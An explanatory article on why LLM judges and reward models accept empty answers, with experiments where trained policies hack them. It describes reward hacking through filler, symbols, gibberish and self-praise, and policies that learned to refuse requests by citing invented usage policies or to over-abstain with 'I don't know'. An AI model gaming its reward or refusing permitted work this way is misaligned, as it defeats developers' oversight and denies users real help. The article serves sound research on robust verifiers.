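# Reward models that score generic or empty responses highly, and how to make them robust

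## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to reward an empty answer?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers use the scores mostly to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A language model that has only learned to imitate text will continue a question in many ways, some of them useless, and developers often use reinforcement learning to favour the good ones. During this stage of training, the language model is called the policy. It generates several responses to a question, the reward model gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded responses more likely.

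What the policy learns therefore depends on the source of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, separates rewards computed by a program from rewards given by a second, trained model. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the answer key or whether code passes its tests, and it returns the same result every time with very little compute. No program can check whether a reply is helpful, so for such tasks developers train a reward model on examples of good and bad responses. Its scores are an approximation, and a policy that produces thousands of responses may produce some that it scores too highly. If training then reinforces those responses, the policy gains reward through the reward model's errors and stops doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

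Many reward models give high scores to vacuous responses, which have no content that answers the question. Examples include a blank space, a colon, and the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step." with no solution after it.

### Three kinds of reward model

Preference reward models are the oldest of the three in language modelling. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to score that response higher, using a loss function that depends only on the difference between the two scores. *RM-R1* (2025) traces the method from early experiments with GPT-2 in 2019 through a 2020 project on summarisation to InstructGPT, the 2022 system that made it standard for models that follow instructions. The output is a single number with no fixed scale, so a score of 3 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.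 There is usually no correct answer to compare the response against.

A verifier has one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function

$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $a^*$ the reference answer and $o$ the policy's response. YES means that the response matches the reference, and gives the policy a reward of 1. NO gives 0. The verifier does not have to solve the problem, only to compare two answers, which ought to be much easier. Most of the verifiers discussed here are themselves language models. A generative verifier writes its verdict as text, sometimes after a passage of reasoning, and a general-purpose chat model with a suitable prompt can do this job without further training; the usual word for a model in that role is "judge". A discriminative verifier has learned to give the verdict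 directly, with no written reasoning before it.

Process reward models score each step of a solution. For a problem $x$ and solution steps $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the total reward as $\sum_t r_t(x, z_{1:t})$, where each term depends on the problem and the steps so far. Scoring each step is useful because a single score at the end of a long solution does not show which step went wrong. A single final score can also reward a correct answer that came from faulty reasoning, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists as a weakness of scoring by outcome alone. Step labels are expensive if people write them, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method that generates them automatically.

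Rewarding an empty answer is a slightly different mistake for each type of reward model. A verifier returns YES to the empty answer, a preference reward model scores filler above a response with content, and a process reward model scores steps highly even though they contain no reasoning. Only the verifier's mistake is a yes-or-no error that one can count directly.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

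Verifiers do most of their work in a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025. For each question the policy samples a group of responses, the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the algorithm (in DeepSeek-R1's case, Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares every response with its group:

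$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable; $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the policy writes eight responses and the verifier accepts one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response gets about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. These values don't depend on why the verifier accepted the response. If seven responses are honest but mistaken attempts and the eighth is a lone colon that the verifier accepts, the update pushes the policy towards the colon. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem this way, when a policy they were training collapsed into reasoning openers.

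RLVR originally used a program as the verifier, and a program that compares strings or formulas will hardly ever accept a colon as an answer. But these programs also reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a rule-based checker that marked "45°" wrong on a geometry problem because the reference answer was π/4. Checkers can also fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The researchers ran three widely used checkers on the responses of a strong open reasoning model. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right about 99% of the time or more. But the simplest checker rejected 22% of the correct answers on the hardest of four mathematical datasets, and the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the correct answers on a general-science dataset.

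Some of this doesn't require a language model. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. These percentages don't estimate how many answers a training run loses, because the rewrites don't occur in real responses at the rates tested. For one checker, Math-Verify in its default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures; it accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Better string cleaning would easily fix that. Rules for converting units or recognising the same fact in different words are much harder to write, so a language model has an advantage there.

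The advantage shows up in training. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small base model on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model's score rose from 2.7% to 8.9% when Math-Verify supplied the reward, and to 21.2% when the paper's own verifier model did. An ordinary chat model as judge raised it to 19.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the specialised verifier. Huang and colleagues found a smaller gain when a language model rechecked only the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. The average over six mathematical benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. This hybrid keeps most of the rule-based checker's precision on ordinary answers, but it doesn't protect against empty ones, because the rules reject a response such as a lone colon and so pass it to the language model.

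### What counts as a vacuous response

The simplest empty answers are blanks and single symbols. Zhao and colleagues tested a single space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, the policy learned on its own to answer with an opening brace, "{".

Reasoning openers are phrases that introduce a solution without containing any of it, such as "Thought process:" and "Solution". Zhao and colleagues also used the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. A longer opener may restate the task, for instance by saying that one must find the mode, median and average of some donations. It then shares vocabulary with the question but makes no progress toward an answer.

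Off-topic and stock replies are more varied, and include gibberish and replies that fit a whole class of questions. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that handle both images and text, describes a pilot run in which the policy learned to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". These replies aren't exactly false, but they don't give a specific value that one could check. A related behavior is self-praise. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following instructions, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses to mislead a verifier that graded them against a list of criteria. Those responses could have other content too, so the remark is sometimes padding on a real answer rather than an empty response.

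The last group consists of truncated, repetitive and refusing outputs. Liu and colleagues found enough of them among the responses of more than 50 language models to give their verifier a third label, Invalid, alongside Correct and Incorrect. A truncated response may contain a page of sound work and counts as vacuous only because it stops before reaching an answer.

All of these differ from a wrong answer that makes a real attempt. If the reference is 41, the response "42" is wrong, but it makes a claim that the verifier can compare with the reference. The boundary is not always clear. Under Liu and colleagues' annotation rules, a response counts as Incorrect if it reasons at length and concludes that the question is unanswerable, but as Invalid if it asks for internet access.

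Both kinds deserve a reward of 0, but they differ in how widely a policy can reuse the verifier's error. If a verifier mistakes 42 for 41, the error applies to one question, and the policy would need a different near miss for the next. But an opener that the verifier accepts may work on every question in the training set, so the policy has to find it only once. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if it follows such a pattern and the policy can produce the pattern often enough for training to reinforce it.

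### Measuring the error

Four quantities describe a verifier's errors. The false positive rate is the share of wrong or vacuous responses that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct.

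The counts in this table are invented. They describe one verifier on 100 real attempts and 100 vacuous responses.

| Responses | Number | Verifier returns YES | Verifier returns NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts, correct | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Real attempts, wrong | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Vacuous responses | 100 | 70 | 30 |

This verifier does well on the real attempts alone, judging 95 of 100 correctly. Its false negative rate is 3/60 and its false positive rate is 2/40, both 5%, and its precision is 57/59, about 97%. When the vacuous responses are added, recall stays at 95% because none of them is correct. But the verifier accepts 70% of them, which raises the false positive rate across all responses that are not correct to 72/140, about 51%, and lowers precision to 57/129, about 44%.

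The verifier is the same in both calculations. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trained policies against verifiers for computer code, notes that precision depends on how common correct responses are, and so on the policy as well as the verifier. Precision on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in training, where the policy writes the responses and can produce more and more empty ones.

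Accuracy hides the problem even more. If a fraction $v$ of the test set is vacuous, this verifier's accuracy is $0.95(1-v) + 0.30v$. When 1% of responses are vacuous, its accuracy is 94.35%, barely below the 95% it scores with none. At 7%, its accuracy is still about 90%, even though it accepts most of the vacuous responses.

Ordinary test sets are at the low end of that range. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept abnormal outputs in theirs, but only 199 of its 2,817 items (7%) are labelled Invalid. That label also covers defective questions and broken reference answers, so the share of vacuous responses is smaller. Huang and colleagues built their 8,000-item test set by giving mathematical problems to capable models, which will produce few blanks or bare openers.

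Like the invented verifier, a real one can be accurate on a test set and still accept empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba released in September 2024, gave the right verdict on 94.3% of the items in VerifyBench, a public test set with human-checked labels. When Zhao and colleagues gave it ten vacuous responses across five sets of questions, it accepted 66.8% of them on average, though that figure varies a lot with the prompt. General-Verifier, a small specialised verifier, scored 67.65% on VerifyBench but accepted only 9.7% of the same vacuous responses. Anyone choosing between the two by test-set accuracy would have picked the one that accepted far more vacuous responses.

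## What happens to a model trained against a judge that accepts empty answers?

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was also the judge in the training run that led Zhao and colleagues to the problem. The policy, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B, was trained with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. It wrote four responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each of 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of instruction data from the web. Apart from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reward depended only on the judge's YES or NO.

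During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. At the same time, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started, rose steeply. Response length and KL divergence both changed quite differently in a comparison run that didn't collapse.

The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions from the same collection. It responded to 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen such phrases made up 99.24% of its responses. The judge rated about 90% of the responses correct, so the reward alone would not have revealed that the model was hardly answering any questions.

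### A more accurate verifier and a worse run

Huang and colleagues started from the same policy model and trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematical problems. To judge its answers, they used their hybrid of a rule-based checker and a language model. In the first run, the language model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that had not been trained as a verifier. They then tried to improve this model by fine-tuning it on its own judgments. A larger model answered 1,000 questions eight times each, GPT-4o and the small model both judged the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 of its judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's.

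Fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on responses that the rule-based checker had rejected. But after about 450 iterations of policy training, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier jumped, while scores from GPT-4o, which graded the policy's responses as an independent check, showed no such improvement. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of random characters. GPT-4o's scores then fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed.

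The best checkpoint of this run averaged 55.6 on the six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for the rule-based checker alone and 57.3 for the hybrid with the untrained verifier. Most of the benefit of adding a language model had therefore disappeared even at the best checkpoint, and the score doesn't measure the policy after its collapse. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of questions and got worse results.

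| Training questions | Test | Before training | Rule-based checker only | With fine-tuned verifier | Reward and GPT-4o check diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Six mathematical benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | After about 450 iterations |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | The same six | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | At 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | After about 200 |

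On the science questions, the policy ended up no better than it was before training. The collapse on DeepScaleR was therefore not a one-off.

It is less certain that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because the two verifiers also had different prompts. The fine-tuned one saw the question and the two answers, while the untrained one saw only the answers. Zhao's group found that judges accept much less filler when the prompt leaves out the question, so the runs don't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

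Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier, in an otherwise identical set-up. At seven checkpoints between steps 50 and 550, the training reward exceeded the GPT-4o reward by 0.0011 to 0.0036, with no upward trend. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 6.9% to 21.7%, with a dip in the middle. The hybrid with the untrained verifier had reached 20.4%.

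This verifier had twice as many parameters as the one that failed, and different training data, so we can't tell from this run alone whether the discriminative format was the reason it didn't fail. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against xVerify-0.5B-I, which is a third the size of the verifier that failed. They saw no exploitation in six runs, even though they had first taught the policies to produce filler. Size is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference.

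### When filler pays

A policy trained against a judge that accepts some filler doesn't always learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues detected no hacking when they trained with General-Verifier, although it accepted filler in some of their tests. Whether a policy drifts towards filler depends on how much reward it would get by trying to answer.

Suppose the policy solves a share $p$ of questions. The verifier accepts its correct answers at rate $r$, its wrong attempts at rate $e$, and a certain piece of filler at rate $f$. A real attempt then earns, on average,

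$$A = p\,r + (1-p)\,e$$

and the filler earns $f$. If the policy writes the filler a share $x$ of the time, its expected reward is $J = x f + (1-x)A$. In the simplest model, one parameter $\theta$ sets that share through $x = 1/(1+\exp(-\theta))$, and the slope that training follows is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = x(1-x)(f - A).$$

The filler becomes more common if $f$ is greater than $A$ and less common if it is smaller. The factor $x(1-x)$ affects only the speed of this change. If the policy almost never writes the filler, the change is very slow, however high the filler's reward is.

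If $p = 0.4$, $r = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, a real attempt gets an average reward of $0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41$, so any filler that the verifier accepts on more than 41% of questions gets a higher reward. In Zhao's run, the verifier accepted the opener on about 90%. With the same $r$ and $e$, the policy would have to solve more than 94% of the questions before real attempts got a higher reward than the opener.

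If the policy solves only 2% of a very hard set of questions, a real attempt earns $0.019 + 0.049 = 0.068$ on average. Accepting filler on one question in ten looks like a minor flaw in a static test, but here filler earns 0.1, which is more than a real attempt. Making the verifier stricter about wrong attempts doesn't help. If $e$ falls to 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.029, because wrong attempts earn less while filler earns the same.

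GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the threshold applies to each question separately. A policy that solves 40% of a training set on average will still encounter questions it never solves, and for those the threshold for filler is only $e$. The policy can then learn to give filler on questions it could have answered, because the same filler is used for every question.

Lyu and colleagues directly tested the effect of question difficulty. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote filler, and only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of 14 known kinds. So they first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by filler, and then ran GRPO for 300 steps with a judge as the only source of reward. They did this in twelve pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in question difficulty. The original policy had solved the hard questions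 once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard questions but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

This is partly because filler had a much lower acceptance rate to beat on hard questions. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses to hard questions and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones. GRPO also divides each reward by the spread within its group, which gives rare successes more weight. Accepted filler was therefore reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard question as on an easy one. A score almost perfectly separated exploited from unexploited filler by combining how often the policy wrote each kind with how far that kind's acceptance rate exceeded the policy's average.

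### Why the worst filler matters more than the average

Static tests often average a verifier's errors over a list of empty or generic responses. During training, a policy samples such responses unevenly, because each update shifts it towards the ones that are rewarded. It can therefore exploit the verifier with a single response that scores above the threshold, even if the average error is low.

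Huang's fine-tuned verifier accepted an average of 18.8% of the team's filler across 13 kinds, and 29.5% of the "empty symbols". When Lyu and colleagues tested individual strings on the same 471 problems, it accepted "{" on 63% of them and "Thought process:" on 61%. In the xVerify run, which trained on the same problem set, GPT-4o gave the policy an average reward between 0.43 and 0.55, which is higher than both filler averages but lower than the rates for the two single strings.

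The untrained verifier accepted "{" on only 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%, both below what honest work earned. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy was too weak to exploit the verifier's flaws. A simpler explanation, based on the threshold, is that exploiting most of the flaws would have earned less than honest work at that level of difficulty. This also fits the results on harder questions, where Lyu's policies exploited the untrained verifier in one run of three and the fine-tuned one in all three.

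Which filler a policy finds first depends on how often the policy writes it, which is $x$ in the slope above, as well as how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rate at which the starting policy produces a kind of filler by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and call the product exposure. Across 36 runs with seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. The filler with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the filler the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six.

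The filler that the judge accepts most often can still take over later in training. In two runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the policy at first wrote "{" more often than "Thought process:", although the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. "{" took over first, and "Thought process:" had replaced it by step 300. Once "{" fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to 69%, so only a response with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. Training therefore tends to move the policy towards the most accepted filler that it still produces. In one run with a different judge, the policy had already stopped producing the better-accepted filler when the first one took over, and nothing replaced it.

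Blocking known strings one at a time achieves little for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs in which the policy had exploited the judge, this time with a rule that rejected one kind of filler. All four policies exploited the judge again. When the rule blocked the filler that the policy had originally settled on, exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different filler.

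In these experiments, the researchers used one small policy and planted the filler themselves. The three control runs without planted filler showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so a natural collapse needs either much more sampling or a policy that already comes close to writing the filler. Huang's run sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions per iteration, or about 3.7 million responses by iteration 450, so a symbol that the policy wrote once in 10,000 attempts would have appeared several hundred times. In Zhao's run, the starting policy probably mattered more, because a pretrained model often begins a solution with a phrase like "Thought process:" and only has to stop there to produce filler.

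### Policies that learn to evade

Several reports from 2026 describe policies that drifted towards evasive or generic text instead of blanks and symbols. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general requests with no reference answer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against the small judges. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy they had invented to fit it, and add their own assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

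This response contains no help, but it scored very well. A policy built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public test that GPT-4.1 judges. It ranked above several much stronger models. In preliminary experiments, the researchers had seen responses designed to win high scores, so they had already added a rule and formatting safeguards against them to the judge's prompt.

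A reward that developers chose deliberately can also lead to evasion. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or admit ignorance. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. In the terms used above, "I don't know" has $f = 0.5$, so it earns more than a real answer whenever that answer would average less than 0.5. The reward was meant to make a model say "I don't know" only when its answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

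The result depended on the judge's recall for each kind of question. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected eleven of the answers. The judge's recall $r$ on these questions was therefore about 0.08, so answering earned much less reward than abstaining. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of new questions about former states' capitals that it had known before training, but it still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had reduced its willingness to answer but left most of its knowledge intact.

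In some runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. This happened even in four of six runs that used the answer key instead of a judge, on a dataset where the untrained model earned 50.7 points out of 100 and a model that always abstains earns 50. Because answering gained so little, the policy could settle on abstention without any error by the verifier. Rewarding a colon is a verifier error, but both failures depend on how the reward for answering compares with the reward for not answering.

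*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training language models to simulate the environments in which software agents act. It reports that the policy inserted self-praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its simulated output, and repeated key terms from the judge's prompt. The developers then made part of the reward depend on a rule-based verifier. This lowers $f$ in the threshold formula, because such phrases get no reward from the verifier.

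### What a penalty for drift can prevent

Reinforcement learning often penalises the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Training then maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ is a weight the developer chooses. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model, which seldom writes filler.

The cost of collapsing into a single response is easy to calculate. If the starting model writes that response with probability $s$, a policy that always writes it has a divergence of $\ln(1/s)$. Compared with staying at the starting model, the collapse therefore pays if

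$$f - A > \beta \ln(1/s).$$

Zhao's run used a penalty weight of 0.01. If the starting model would write a particular opener and then stop in one of every 10,000 responses, $\ln(1/s)$ is about 9.2, so the penalty is 0.01 × 9.2, or about 0.09. If the judge accepts the opener 90% of the time and real attempts score 0.41, switching to the opener gains 0.49, more than five times the penalty. A weight of about 0.053 would cancel the gain in this example.

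A page of random characters is much less probable. If the starting model would produce one with probability $10^{-30}$, the KL penalty at the same weight is 0.69, which is more than the gain. Huang's run had no KL penalty. Even a small one might have prevented the gibberish, though it would have done less to prevent a lone brace.

In practice the penalty is weaker than this calculation implies, because many training set-ups normalise the rewards first. GRPO divides rewards by the group's spread, which can turn a small difference in reward into a large update, but the weight $\beta$ doesn't increase to match. This may partly explain why Yue and Vance's models drifted to "I don't know" even with a weight of 0.2, 20 times Zhao's.

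A heavier KL penalty also slows useful learning, because it applies to every change in the policy, including better reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because they had not seen it improve performance. It can outweigh the reward for filler that the starting model rarely produces and delay a collapse, but it can't remove the reward for filler that the starting model already produces fairly often.

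### Warning signs in the training curves

In Zhao's run, response length was the clearest sign that the model was exploiting the judge. Responses fell to under 30 tokens on questions that need several steps of work, which is hard to explain in any other way. But length doesn't reveal other kinds of filler, because random characters can run as long as a real solution and an invented usage policy takes up a paragraph.

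The KL divergence would reveal some of those, since gibberish is very unlike the starting model's output. But it is harder to interpret, because successful training raises it too. Policies usually get better at mathematics gradually, so a sudden surge is more suspicious than a high value, especially if the training reward jumps at the same time, as it did after 450 iterations of Huang's run.

The most direct check is to have a second judge grade a sample of the policy's responses. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 training questions and compared GPT-4o's reward with the verifier's. In the science run the difference grew to about 0.2, but with xVerify it was less than 0.004. Responses that only the verifier accepts raise the difference and responses that only GPT-4o accepts lower it, so it can be small even when the verifier makes errors in both directions.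 A steady rise is still strong evidence that the policy is exploiting the verifier.

This check fails if both judges accept the same filler. In Zhao's tests, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 42.6% of one set of mathematical problems, so it might have missed part of a collapse into that opener. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that score without reasoning, the training reward rose while gpt-oss-120b's score fell, which made the hacking obvious. With reasoning judges, both scores rose, and the researchers found the invented refusals only by reading the responses.

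Overall averages can also hide evasion. For every 100 new questions, the models that Yue and Vance trained with strict judges declined to answer 25.5 whose answers they knew. Models trained with random rejections, at the same overall rate of abstention, declined 26.6 such questions. Only counting by question type showed that the strictly judged models had stopped giving most of the capitals of former states that they knew.

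A simpler check is to look for repetition, which doesn't require judging whether an answer is right. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o read batches of responses and scored them for odd tokens and repeated openings or closings. It found that nearly every response from the smallest Qwen policy began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of those responses were truthful, so a shared opening doesn't prove that responses are empty, but it is a reason to read them. Counting identical responses would have been enough to catch the problem in Zhao's run, where one two-word phrase made up 94% of the output.

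## How often do judges accept empty answers?

A static test measures this error without training a policy. The tester gives a judge a question, its reference answer and a fixed vacuous response, and records the verdict. Every YES is an error, so nobody has to label the responses. Judges of open-ended chat failed a similar test in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which answered every prompt with the same crafted, irrelevant reply. The reply's win rate was 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correction for length, and 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, matching or beating the best real models of the time.

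Unlike those judges, a verifier has a correct answer to compare the reply with, so one would expect it to reject a lone colon almost every time.

### Ten responses on five sets of questions

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 18,252 questions from five sets:

- Multi-subject RLVR: 6,000 factual and common-sense questions from many fields
- NaturalReasoning: 5,000 open-ended reasoning questions
- GSM8K: 1,319 problems in grade-school arithmetic
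- MATH: 5,000 problems in high-school mathematics
- AIME 1983–2024: 933 problems from a difficult competition for high-school students

Each judge gave one verdict on each of the ten empty responses to every question, for a total of more than 180,000 verdicts per judge. The responses were the four blanks and symbols, three English openers, and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output instead of sampling.

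The general-purpose models all received the same prompt, with instructions to compare only the final answer with the reference and to output NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". A judge that accepts a colon under this prompt fails to follow an explicit instruction. The specialised verifiers used their own default prompts, so their rates depend on the prompt as well as the model.

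The average in this table covers all ten responses and gives each set of questions equal weight. The worst rate is the highest rate for a single response on a single set. The table omits the verifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject such responses.

| Judge | Average false positive rate (%) | Worst rate (%) | Where the worst rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | Blank, AIME |
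| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | Blank, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | Blank, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
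| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | Blank, NaturalReasoning |

The two LLaMA models and Qwen2.5-72B, all open models from 2024, accepted most of the vacuous responses. The three proprietary models (GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, and Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic) accepted far fewer on average. But each of them accepted at least one of the vacuous responses on more than a third of the questions in at least one set.

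Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are specialised verifiers, and the rates at which they accept vacuous responses differ widely. Omni-Judge, built for olympiad mathematics, had almost the same average rate as GPT-4o. Multi-sub RM accepted only 1.1%, far less than either. This is surprising because it was trained on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 66.8%. The responses in the training data came from a small Qwen model answering real questions, so the data probably included many of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on ordinary answers and few of its mistakes on vacuous ones.

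Chance explains very little of this variation. Even on the AIME questions, the smallest of the five sets, a rate of 50% has a standard error of only about 1.6 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that all the rates come from ten strings, with one prompt per judge.

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they can have systematic false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. A policy can exploit this error only by giving a number within one of the correct answer, so a blank response wouldn't work.

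### Accuracy on ordinary answers

The large general-purpose judges perform similarly on ordinary responses. LLaMA3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 all scored between 92.5% and 95.7% on VerifyBench, but the average rates at which they accepted vacuous responses ranged from 6.0% to 80.6%. Zhao and colleagues also had five people judge 500 ordinary responses and compared their majority verdicts with the models'. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 for identical verdicts), was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.81 for LLaMA3-70B.

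A harder test separates the five large judges better. On VerifyBench-Hard, their scores put them in exactly the same order as their resistance to vacuous responses:

| Judge | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) | Average false positive rate on vacuous responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 85.3 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 84.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 78.3 | 66.8 |
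| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5 | 77.1 | 80.6 |

Five judges are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern does not hold for the others. General-Verifier scored only 50.2% on the hard test but accepted less filler than GPT-4o. High accuracy on difficult comparisons may be a good sign in a large general-purpose model, but it is no substitute for testing the model on empty answers.

### Which responses pass, and on which questions

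Changing a single character can greatly change how often a judge accepts an empty answer. General-Verifier accepted a blank on 66.8% of the MATH problems but a full stop on only 1.3%. On the AIME questions, it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and a blank 50.5% of the time. It accepted each of the other eight responses at most 5.7% of the time, so the first two account for almost all of its 14.7% average on that set.

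Claude 4 Sonnet was also weakest on blanks and colons in mathematics. It accepted a blank on 57.7% of MATH problems and a colon on 53.6%, compared with 9.6% for a comma. GPT-4o accepted English openers more often than symbols. On GSM8K, it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of problems, a blank on 35.9%, a colon on 24.4% and a comma on 0.3%.

Some judges' acceptance rates varied widely across languages. On the AIME questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the English "Solution" 90.9% of the time and its Chinese counterpart 88.2% of the time, but the Spanish word only 27.7% and the Japanese word 12.9%. LLaMA3-70B accepted each of the four words between 89.8% and 93.1% of the time. The words aren't perfect translations, since the Spanish "respuesta" usually means "answer", so these gaps don't measure the effect of language alone. Still, an English-only test can miss a weakness.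 For example, GPT-4o accepted the Chinese word on 33.9% of the NaturalReasoning questions.

The set of questions matters as well, and it affects the judges in different ways. These are the average false positive rates over the ten responses, in per cent:

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
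| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
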